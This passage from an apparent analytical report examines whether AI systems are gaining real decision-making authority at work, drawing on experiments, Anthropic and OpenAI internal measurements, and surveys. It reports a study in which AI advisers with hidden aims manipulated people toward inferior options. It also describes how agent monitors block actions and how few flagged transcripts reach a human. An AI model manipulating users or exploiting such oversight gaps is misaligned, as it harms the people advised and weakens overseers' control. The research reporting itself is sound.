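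Asking for the user's view first might help less than hoped. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, in which the first figure mentioned tends to pull later estimates towards it. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its lean before the analyst had taken a position. But the agent speaking first can't fully explain the result, because most analysts who had already stated a view also gave way when the agent disagreed. A confident human colleague might have had the same effect. The trial had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people yield more readily to AI than to one another.

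### When the advice is bad

The trial offered only defensible options, so it couldn't show whether people would follow an AI's advice to choose a worse one. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each of their 233 participants considered three everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and then rated the options again.

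PNAS published the final version of the study in September 2026. One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second had an adviser with a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third group had an adviser with the same aim and a set of established influence tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the hidden aim shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial problems and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

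The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect, and they may have made the hidden aim easier to notice. The 2025 version reports that, in the financial problems, 29% of people whose adviser used tactics mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called their adviser helpful (79% and 87%, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser).

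People still have reason to consult such advisers. In the 2025 version, about 32% of those who asked the neutral adviser about a purchase switched to the best option, while only about 5% did so after consulting an adviser with a hidden aim. Openness to advice helped people who had the neutral adviser and harmed those who had the other, and they lacked a way to tell which one they had. The decisions involved hypothetical purchases and personal problems, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a professional making a decision at work.

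In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to professional work. Their AI agent tended to make a particular mistake but had no hidden aim. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists attempt a take-home assignment that a large American software company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model with the agent that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and the written brief included a warning about this.

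When given only the brief, the agent invents a substitute for the missing information and then predicts that substitute from the same data it used to invent it. It might label people who attend few meetings as likely leavers, then use meeting attendance to predict who will leave. The resulting model predicts these labels with a reported accuracy of 90% or more but provides no information about who actually leaves. Of the 20 notebooks participants submitted, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had this flaw.

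Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better, so their trust doesn't seem warranted. Ma and colleagues present these results as a source of hypotheses, which is appropriate because the study had 20 participants and didn't randomly assign how much they delegated.

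Expertise seems to have helped here, whereas experience did not reliably protect the analysts in the coin-flip trial. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A trained person can find a circular prediction because it is an error. Preferring yield per hectare is not an error, so a reviewer who checks the analysis for mistakes will approve it in good faith. If this is right, hiring more expert reviewers would protect against bad work much better than against a transfer of authority.

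### When people rely on AI too little, or with good reason

People can also rely too little on AI. Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors (2023) had professional radiologists assess X-ray cases with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve diagnosis on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Compared with an ideal calculation that weights both sources by how informative they are, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and too much to their own reading.

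The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. Agarwal and co-authors concluded that, unless hospitals could correct these mistakes, giving a case to either a radiologist or the AI would usually be better than having a radiologist decide with the AI's help.

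The radiologists kept their real authority, and patients would have been better off if they had given some of it up. Several things could explain why the radiologists kept it and the analysts did not. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and had looked at the image themselves. Their AI gave only a probability, while the analysts' agent gave reasons and did most of the work. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't assume that the 72-point effect holds whenever people work with AI.

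Relying on AI can greatly improve results when its answers can be checked. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort reports of suspected scam emails. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than the control group's, and they correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many scams per minute. Microsoft was testing its own product. Still, warranted trust can develop in this kind of work because an email either is a scam or isn't, so an employer can score the agent's past verdicts and learn when to rely on them.

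A cooperative can't build such a record on how to weight its farms, because no later event will show that one weighting was correct. The cooperative could find out whether the service raised yields, but not whether it should care about the average farm or the average tonne. On such questions, a person can have good reason to listen to the AI's arguments, but the AI's past accuracy isn't a good reason to let it decide.

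### What happens at work

Experiments with invented cooperatives and hypothetical purchases can show that people give authority to AI, but not how often they do so in their jobs. One large field study suggests that reviewers still check code rather than simply clicking "approve". Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. After coding agents arrived, code reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. They identify review as a bottleneck that stops much of the gain in coding speed from reaching final output.

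But more revisions don't necessarily mean that reviewers have kept control. Suppose that before agents arrived, 10 of every 100 changes were flawed and reviewers caught 8. If 30 are now flawed and they catch 15, revisions have almost doubled, but the share of flaws caught has fallen from 80% to 50%. Reviewers also look mainly for faults, so they may send back a change three times for bugs without ever asking whether the agent chose the right database.

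A field experiment in Peru shows that researchers can collect more direct evidence. For *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency and randomised suggested completion dates case by case. The suggestions raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. This is a small effect compared with 72, and a suggested deadline is not a recommendation about how to decide a case. But the essential part of the design is that the researchers varied a suggestion at random while the agency carried on with its real work. Automation did not always help in the experiment. When an algorithm instead of a manager assigned some analysts their lists of cases, timely completion fell by 5 points.

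A bank could run a similar test on loans for which either of two sets of terms would be acceptable. The system would recommend one set at random, and the bank would compare how often officers chose each set under each recommendation. A gap near zero would mean that officers still decide and that a task count misses little here. A gap near 72 points, with real money at stake and an AI not instructed to argue for a side, would be strong evidence that authority had moved to the AI even though officers still signed off. The bank would need about 260 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 17 points. Repeated decisions by the same officer would count for less than decisions by different officers.

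The size of the gap would still not show why officers followed the system. For some loans, the bank could have officers record their own choice before seeing the recommendation, which would show how often the system changes their minds. For others, the system could leave out its reasons, to test whether officers defer to it or are persuaded by its reasons. In test cases that don't affect customers, the bank could include recommendations it knows to be wrong. Officers who reject those and accept the sound ones are using judgement, even if their overall approval rate is very high.

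Such a trial should also run for months. Herdagdelen and colleagues observed each analyst for about an hour with an agent whose leanings were new to them. An officer who works with the same system every day might learn to correct for its leanings, or she might find it right so often that she stops forming her own view.

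## Is AI's share of decisions moving differently from its share of tasks?

To tell whether AI's share of the decisions in a workplace is growing or simply follows the amount of work AI does, someone has to count both decisions and tasks over months. An experiment can show only how much authority an AI system has over a choice on the day of the test. The most detailed published counts come from Anthropic, which has studied who makes the decisions when people use its coding agent and has graded how far AI carries the company's own research.

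### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that some 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed every meaningful decision in each transcript, labelled it as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and credited it to either the person or Claude. This gave each session two figures, the person's share of planning decisions and their share of execution decisions.

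On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Keeping the planning and execution figures separate is sensible because a single total would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose a session contains 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions. At the average rates, Claude makes 1.5 of the planning decisions and 16 of the execution decisions, or 70% of the total. If the classifier had grouped the execution work into 5 larger decisions, Claude's share would be 55% for the same session.

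The split between planning and execution can miss important decisions that look like execution. For example, an agent writing a script to clean up a bank's customer records might drop everyone with no recorded income, which would appear in the transcript as one line of code among hundreds. The classifier could easily label that choice as execution, where Claude makes 80% of the decisions and few people look closely.

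AI may also have strongly influenced a planning decision credited to a person, as the coin-flip trial showed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of how often this could happen. When Claude Code stops work on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) is to ask the user to choose between approaches it has proposed. The user then picks one, and a classifier would reasonably credit the user with the decision.

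### More work per instruction

Anthropic also counted how many actions, such as reading a file or running a command, Claude takes after each prompt.

| Sessions | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| The person makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
| All sessions | about 10 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |
| The person is a novice at the task | about 5 |
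| The person is an expert at the task | about 12 |

Claude does more work per instruction when it controls the planning. It also does more when the user knows the subject well, and the difference between novices and experts remains after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. The amount of work therefore doesn't reliably show how much control Claude has. A chain of 14 actions might come from a user who has handed over the whole problem, or from an accountant who has told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules to enforce.

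Claude rated the users' expertise, partly by looking at whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. People who keep control are therefore more likely to be counted as experts. This weakens any claim that expertise causes people to keep control, but the amount of work AI does per instruction is still a poor guide to who is in charge.

### The missing trend

The 70% and 20% are averages for the whole seven months. The main report gives no monthly series for them, so they can't show whether people's share of planning is falling.

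Between October and April, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work costs on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Changes in the mix of work can change the average share of decisions that people make. If people made 60% of the planning decisions when fixing code and 75% in everything else (both figures are invented), the fall in fixing would raise their overall share from 70% to 72% without anyone behaving differently. A useful trend would have to compare decision shares within the same kinds of work.

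Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person exchanging messages with it, and calls this "a substantial share of activity". If such runs made up 30% of the total and people made only 20% of the planning decisions in them, including them would bring the overall human share to 55%. The correction might be smaller, because someone who sets up a nightly job may have made every important decision before the first run, and the transcripts of later runs would not show those decisions. In either case, a shift from interactive to automatic use would remove decisions from the data just as people stopped making them one by one.

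The classifier may also be inaccurate. Anthropic found that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a fairly low bar, and says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard. A constant error would have little effect on a trend, but it could put the 70% figure off by several points.

### Approving less and interrupting more

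The earlier study of agent autonomy, from February 2026, does report changes, but in how people supervise the agent, not in who decides. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

Over the same range, the share of turns in which users stopped Claude partway through its work rose from 5% among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one prompt and everything Claude does in response. A typical session has about four turns, so interruptions rose from roughly one every five sessions to one every three. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

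Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step beforehand to watching and stepping in. Counting only approvals would make it look as though experienced users had given up control, when many may have been using it better.

But the evidence has a selection problem. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably liked and trusted it from the start. Part of the difference between newer and more experienced accounts may therefore reflect which users stay. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions however the user supervises.

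Two other figures in the study track change over time, and they don't agree very well. The longest turns, those in the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that staff were giving up decisions, but could equally mean that Claude was making fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

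The study also looked beyond Claude Code, at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. People appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic found in its own checks that the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The gap fits poorly with the assumption that people keep the difficult work and leave the easy work to AI. But complex tasks aren't necessarily the important ones, since writing a compiler seldom harms anyone, while a one-line email to a customer can't be taken back.

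### Anthropic's grades for its own research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is the only data set that reports a change in something like leadership. It applies Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation levels to the work of building Anthropic's own models.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the grade.

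In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none of it was fully autonomous.

AI "leads" a task at grade 4, meaning it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the step from collaborating to leading as AI "making more consequential decisions", such as which direction to take research. But a task can reach grade 4 without that clear transfer of authority. If a researcher decides on an experiment, describes it to Claude in one sentence and checks the finished result, the task counts as led by AI even though the researcher made the most important decision. So the 26% is best read as the share of work in which people no longer direct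 the individual steps. They may have handed over real authority in anywhere from very little of that work to all of it.

The jump from 1% to 26% in the share of tasks led by AI shouldn't be read as a steady four points a month, because a share above a threshold rises slowly while most tasks are far below it and very fast once they get close. As an illustration, suppose every task has an underlying score that the grades round to the nearest whole number, and the scores follow a bell curve whose width stays the same. If collaboration is grade 3, the published figures imply that the average task scored about 2.3 in February and 3.2 in August. That rise of most of a grade in six months is a large change in how people work. A second rise of the same size would take the share led by AI from 26% to about 85%, though this is not a forecast.

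Having Claude grade Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, and it's hard to say which way it would bias the result. Written records probably understate what people decide in conversation, which would make Claude look more dominant than it is. If Anthropic graded February's work against a list of tasks drawn from July, the comparison would also miss any work that staff were doing in February but had dropped by the summer.

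Outside evidence broadly supports the claim that people still direct the most important work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself. However, METR assessed the pace of research, not who makes the decisions. Readers also can't check much of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

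### Fifty transcripts a week

The same measurements include figures on oversight, which help show who can overrule the agents in practice. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, counting every action an agent was about to take as a decision. These decisions are much smaller than those in the study of coding sessions. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of them (roughly one in 47,000) before they happened, which comes to about 21,000 blocks in a month for a billion actions.

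A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person.

The researchers who asked for Claude's work see the results, so people look at more than 50 pieces of it a week. Most human oversight probably happens this way. But machines make nearly all the judgements about whether an agent overstepped its limits, and they also choose the few cases that reach a person, so those cases are as poor a guide to the rest as the bank's referred applications were. If one in 1,000 of the other 99,950 flagged transcripts deserved human attention, that would be about 100 a week, twice as many as people read.

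Any list of research tasks would miss all of this, because nobody's job included checking transcripts that no one had read before.

### Two pictures of one workplace

According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, a far higher figure than 26%. Readers might conclude from the 90% figure alone that AI runs the company, or from the 26% alone that people were still doing most of the work.

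| | Share of code | Share of research led |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Contributions to the codebase | Tasks in AI research and development |
| Latest figure | over 90% (September 2026) | about 26% (August 2026) |
| What qualifies | Claude wrote it | Claude does most of it from a general request |

The code and research-task measures aren't strictly comparable. Research includes choosing projects, reading results and persuading colleagues, none of which appears in a codebase, and the codebase may include plenty of software unrelated to research. Code also counts as Claude's even if an engineer directed it closely, whereas close direction keeps a task below grade 4.

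Growth in the volume of code has also distorted the first figure. 金融界 reports that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would now account for about 2% of the code, and Claude for the other 98%. Engineers almost certainly do write less by hand now. But Claude's share of the code could have passed 90% through growth alone, even if no engineer spent less time programming, so it is a poor measure of how much of engineers' former work AI has taken over.

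A fairer comparison uses Anthropic's grades alone, which cover the same tasks in the same month with the same evaluator. By those grades, AI does a substantial part of over 90% of the work and leads 26% of it. The gap between the two shares therefore doesn't come from mixing two sources.

Whether leading also grew faster than writing code depends on how much of the code Claude was writing in February. Suppose, for illustration, that its share was 80% then and 90% in September. The code share would have risen by 10 points while the leadership share rose by 25, but part of that difference arises because a share already at 80% has little room to rise. Comparing odds allows for this. The odds that Claude wrote a given piece of code would have gone from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a little more than double. The odds that it led a given task went from at most 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3, an increase of roughly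 35 times or more. But if Claude had written only 20% of the code in February and still 90% in September, the odds for code would have risen 36-fold, about as much as the odds for leading.

Anthropic's grades show AI's leadership of the work rising quickly in 2026 but remaining far below its participation in the work. They don't show that leadership rose faster than participation.

### A second laboratory

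OpenAI's figures on its own researchers point the same way, though they measure different things. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026 the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. If they counted equally, AI's share of research labour would have risen from under half to about three quarters in less than three months.

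OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's categories of research work. Technical help and monitoring training runs had grown noticeably since January, along with writing code. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI says its staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

This evidence that people have kept the planning is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces, and decisions are short. An agent might use 200 tokens to recommend one experiment out of ten and 50,000 to program it. Planning would then be 0.4% of its output even if the researcher accepted every recommendation. Weighting by tokens has the same problem as weighting a loan officer's tasks by time, probably to a greater degree.

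Over the six months before OpenAI's report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents completed the rest without help, and success rates were rising. OpenAI also describes a change in who researchers turn to for help. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this mostly as the removal of a bottleneck, which it is, but a colleague who explains why an experiment failed also often influences what happens next, so some of that influence has presumably moved to the agents.

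### What each view can claim

These data give reasonable support to the view that decision-making authority can move to AI separately from tasks. In one workplace, AI took part in nearly all the work but led only a quarter of it, up from almost nothing six months earlier. A statistic that recorded only whether AI helps with a task could not have distinguished the work AI led from the rest of the work it took part in.

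AI's share of the labour also rose as leadership moved, because AI does more of a task at grade 4 than at grade 3. If it does 60% of the labour at grade 3 and 85% at grade 4 (again invented figures), moving a quarter of all tasks from grade 3 to grade 4 adds about 6 points to AI's share of the labour. A careful count of labour would have detected this increase, but it is much smaller than the 25-point shift in leadership.

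Defenders of task counts can fairly reply that Anthropic's index, which grades each task on a list and adds up the results, is itself a task count and clearly showed the shift. This is evidence that task lists can detect such shifts, although this one did so only because it included Epoch AI's grades. Defenders can also point to the order of events. Claude was making most of the execution decisions in coding sessions between October and April, when it led almost none of Anthropic's research, and by August it led a quarter. If execution decisions reliably moved to AI first, a rising task share would give early warning of a transfer of authority and a second statistic would be unnecessary, but one company's experience can't establish that they do.

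The coding sessions best support the view that jobs are bundles. A programmer used to decide both what software should do in detail and how to write it. Now people make most of the first kind of decision and Claude makes most of the second. The people needn't be programmers. Anthropic found that in sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved a verifiable success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the subject made more difference, since across all sessions the rate was 15% for novices and between 28% and 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a lawyer builds a tool to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts, Claude makes programming decisions that were never the lawyer's. A programmer would have made them, but the lawyer's firm didn't hire one. Programming isn't on the lawyer's list of tasks, and the programmer's list hasn't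 changed.

All three readings depend on data from two AI companies, and most of that data concerns software work and Claude. Anthropic's research staff are far from typical workers because they build the system, know its faults, and have an employer with a strong incentive to use it as much as possible. Software is also unusually easy to check, since people can run the code and see whether it works. As Anthropic points out, verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

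Authority won't necessarily move more slowly in those fields. Difficult checking may make a hospital or a bank slower to adopt AI. But Aghion and Tirole's model implies that once it has, its staff will check less, because each check takes more effort, and the AI's choices will stand more often. AI's share of tasks could then be lower than in software while its share of real authority over those tasks was higher. We can't tell from the coding data which effect is stronger.

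### The figures that would settle it

To decide between the three views, researchers would need to follow the same workplaces for at least a year and report, each month and for each kind of work, the share of the work that AI does and the share of planning decisions that it makes. They would also need to include automatic runs and the decisions people made when setting them up.

Suppose AI's share of the work in a bank's lending department rose from 60% to 62% over a year, while its share of planning decisions rose from 30% to 50%. A task count would miss this transfer of decisions. A task count would be enough if AI's share of planning decisions changed only when its share of the work did, and by an amount predictable from that change. The bundle view would gain support if departments where AI did the same share of the work had very different shares of planning decisions made by AI, depending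 on how they had divided up their jobs.

Anthropic could publish part of this now. It has the month, kind of work and decision shares for each of its 400,000 sessions, and it already compares sessions of the same kind, value and month when it estimates what expertise is worth. The same comparison for planning decisions would show whether the human share was still 70% in April 2026 or had begun to fall.

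## Who gains the authority, and can people take it back?

When a loan officer loses her say over interest rates, that authority could pass to an AI system, to a manager at head office who now sets rates through software, to the company that trained the model, or to colleagues who share the work. A survey of the officer's discretion might record the same loss in each case.

Only some of these changes disempower people in general. If a manager starts setting the rates, the loan officer loses influence and may have good reason to resent it, but applicants and regulators still have a person to argue with. If the AI sets the rates and nobody at the bank can change them, no person has gained the influence the officer lost. The AI supplier's position is less clear, because its staff shaped the model's general tendencies but never see the loan.

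### Managers and colleagues

In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026) argue that software can reduce the need for managers in two ways. Monitoring tools let each manager supervise more people, while shared planning tools let staff coordinate with one another, so they need less supervision. Both kinds of tool leave a firm with fewer managers for its size, but only the planning tools reliably pass decisions down to staff.

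Suppose 120 employees each need three hours of supervision a week and a manager can provide 30, so the firm needs 12 managers. Monitoring software that lets a manager do 45 hours' worth of supervision in the same week cuts the number to 8. A planning tool that reduces each employee's need to two hours also cuts it to 8. A count of managers would be the same in both cases, but the monitoring software leaves eight people with all the control that twelve used to share, while the planning tool removes a third of the supervision and leaves staff to make the decisions it covered.

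Gulati and colleagues tested the prediction about planning tools on 3,017 US public companies between 2010 and 2019, using about 27 million job advertisements and employees' online career histories. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for workers with experience in Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen, three widely used planning tools. They compared 622 adopters with 941 similar firms that never adopted one.

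After adoption, managers' share of employees fell by 0.8 percentage points, or 3.2% of its average level of about 25%. Adopters still added managers, but more slowly than other staff. Their job advertisements for non-managers used 5.2% more words about deciding independently and listed 7.2% more skills for working with peers.

These effects are modest, and Gulati and colleagues say they can't be confident that the tools caused them, because firms chose whether to adopt. Firms that adopted Tableau, a charting program with no direct use in collaboration, showed no such change, which is some evidence that the tools did have an effect. A harder problem is that an advertisement for someone who "works independently" shows what an employer wants, but the person hired may have no more authority than someone in that job had before.

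The prediction that monitoring software concentrates authority remains untested, but it fits the 2014 study by Bloom and colleagues. In that study, workers had less autonomy at firms that used more communication technology and more autonomy at firms that used more information technology.

The data also end before AI agents existed. Gulati and colleagues expect that AI could work in either way, or could even increase the need for managers at first by making work more complicated. Their two categories don't cover the possibility that decisions move to the AI itself. In 2015, people didn't ask planning tools such as Jira what to do, so when a tool took a decision away from a manager, another person had to make it. If a junior employee now takes her questions to an AI assistant instead of her manager, the firm may look less hierarchical while the assistant settles much of what the manager used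 to.

### What managers and workers report

Monitoring tools are already common. In a 2025 employer survey, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about "algorithmic management", meaning software that automates or supports managers' tasks. About 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The survey covered 15 uses, from allocating shifts to penalizing poor performance. The 90% figure doesn't measure AI's authority, because the tools need not involve AI and include software that only records working hours.

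Countries differ more in their use of the more intrusive tools. About 90% of American firms used software to evaluate workers, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a trade-union response to the survey, reports that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. The same kinds of software are on sale in all six countries, so the technology alone doesn't determine how much control managers take.

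Of the managers who used such tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, which the OECD attributes partly to greater autonomy. But in a survey of Swedish warehouse workers summarised by FEPS, a European policy foundation, those more exposed to algorithmic control felt less autonomy and trust. Together, the surveys suggest that discretion has moved from workers to managers, although they covered different people in different jobs, and Swedish employers may use the most software where workers already had little freedom.

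As in the coin-flip trial, managers' reports of feeling in charge are weak evidence of who decides. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. A manager who cannot follow the logic has formal authority over the result but probably not much real authority, even if she feels free to decide.

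### Workers who supervise AI

Some workers become supervisors of AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises three years of MIT research that drew on interviews and workshops with more than 50 companies. *How is this time different?*, an earlier post by the same working group, says the research focused on about 20 of them. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people who used to carry out a process by hand increasingly oversee and analyse what AI produces.

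The full report from the MIT Industrial Performance Center finds that jobs supervising automation vary widely. People who operate nuclear plants or aerospace systems usually have interesting, well-paid work. People who watch over automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers have more trouble filling those jobs. The report describes a similar range developing around AI, from tedious review of generated content to skilled work interpreting and troubleshooting it.

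Part of the difference is probably authority. A reactor operator is trained to recognise a fault and has the right to shut the plant down. Someone who reviews 300 AI-written product descriptions a day can reject one, but has no influence over how the system writes the next 300. A task list could miss this difference by describing both jobs as "monitor automated output".

The MIT researchers also found that employees have considerable discretion over how they use AI tools and can often shape how the tools affect their working day. This control counts against the idea that authority only moves away from workers. However, people who are free to decide how to use a tool may still follow its advice nearly every time, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial did. Interviews at selected companies also can't show how many supervisory jobs are of the better kind.

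### The company that supplies the model

When a bank uses AI to take decisions back from its officers, some of the authority may pass to the AI's supplier. *Behavioural feasible set*, by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, argues that firms inherit value judgements from the companies that supply their AI. The supplier trains the model towards certain values, such as safety and honesty. The firm's instructions and the employee's phrasing can then change the model's recommendations only within the range that training left open, which Park calls the behavioural feasible set.

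Suppose a model recommends the option that fits its trained values with probability p when someone asks a neutral question. To make it favour the other option, the firm's instructions must shift its behaviour by at least

κ = ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))].

Here κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The required shift is zero when p is 0.5, 0.51 when p is 0.9, and 2.76 when p is 0.999. A model that nearly always gives the same answer is therefore much harder to move than one that only leans toward it. No prompt can produce a larger shift than training allows.

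Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a food company's tests show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop and find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: a reminder of the duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and a threat from competitors. A reversal means that most answers switched away from the option that fits the trained values.

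| Model | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before instruction and value training | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 after that training | 5 of 57 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 | 2% |

In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, the GPT model reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so a firm's choice of supplier partly determines which trade-offs it can still negotiate. In a second experiment, Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The training replaced one set of priorities with another instead of making the model neutral. Before the training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 28% for shareholders and 42% for customers.

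The contrast between the two versions of Llama is less dramatic than it looks because, in the cases that counted, the untrained version initially favoured the value-consistent option only 58% of the time. A slight push or random variation could produce a reversal, and its initial choices may not have reflected a stable preference. Firmness can also be a virtue, since few people would want a food safety officer who gave in two thirds of the time when somebody mentioned shareholders.

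The experiment used short prompts and small models, and a firm that explained its policy at length might have more success. Because the question supplied both options, the experiment shows a limit on what a model will recommend, but doesn't directly show whether the model limits which options a firm sees. A model that would never recommend an option may well leave it off a list, but Park didn't test this.

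The supplier's influence is unusual because nobody needs to exercise it deliberately. A model update could change the bank's lending overnight without anyone at either company deciding that it should. The bank can accept the change, switch suppliers or stop using AI for those decisions, but it can't bargain over a single loan with the people who trained the model.

### When many firms use one model

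A shared model matters more to the people affected than to any single firm. Suppose five banks each refuse 30% of applicants. If their officers judge independently, all five banks refuse about 0.24% of applicants (0.3⁵). If the banks all follow the same model and it gives each applicant the same verdict every time, all five refuse 30%. If the model determines the outcome in 72% of cases at each bank, as the agent did in the coin-flip trial, and officers judge the rest independently, all five refuse about 10%.

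Every bank still refuses 30% of its applicants, so an audit of any one bank would find nothing new. The example exaggerates the change, because human lenders read the same credit files and were never fully independent. But it shows how an applicant can lose the chance of a second opinion while each bank's refusal rate stays the same.

The economic case against firms sharing an algorithm applies even when the algorithm is good. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when competing firms all adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. This can happen because the firms now make the same mistakes, so they lose the partial cancelling out that occurs when mistakes are independent.

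Suppliers don't have to intend any of this. If hundreds of firms asked the agent from the coin-flip trial how to measure productivity, without assigning it a side, most would get the same answer, and a convention that no person had argued for could spread through an industry.

### Why chat records say little about workplaces

The largest study of people handing judgement to AI covers private life more than work. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower its user: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. An AI classifier rated each risk from none to severe.

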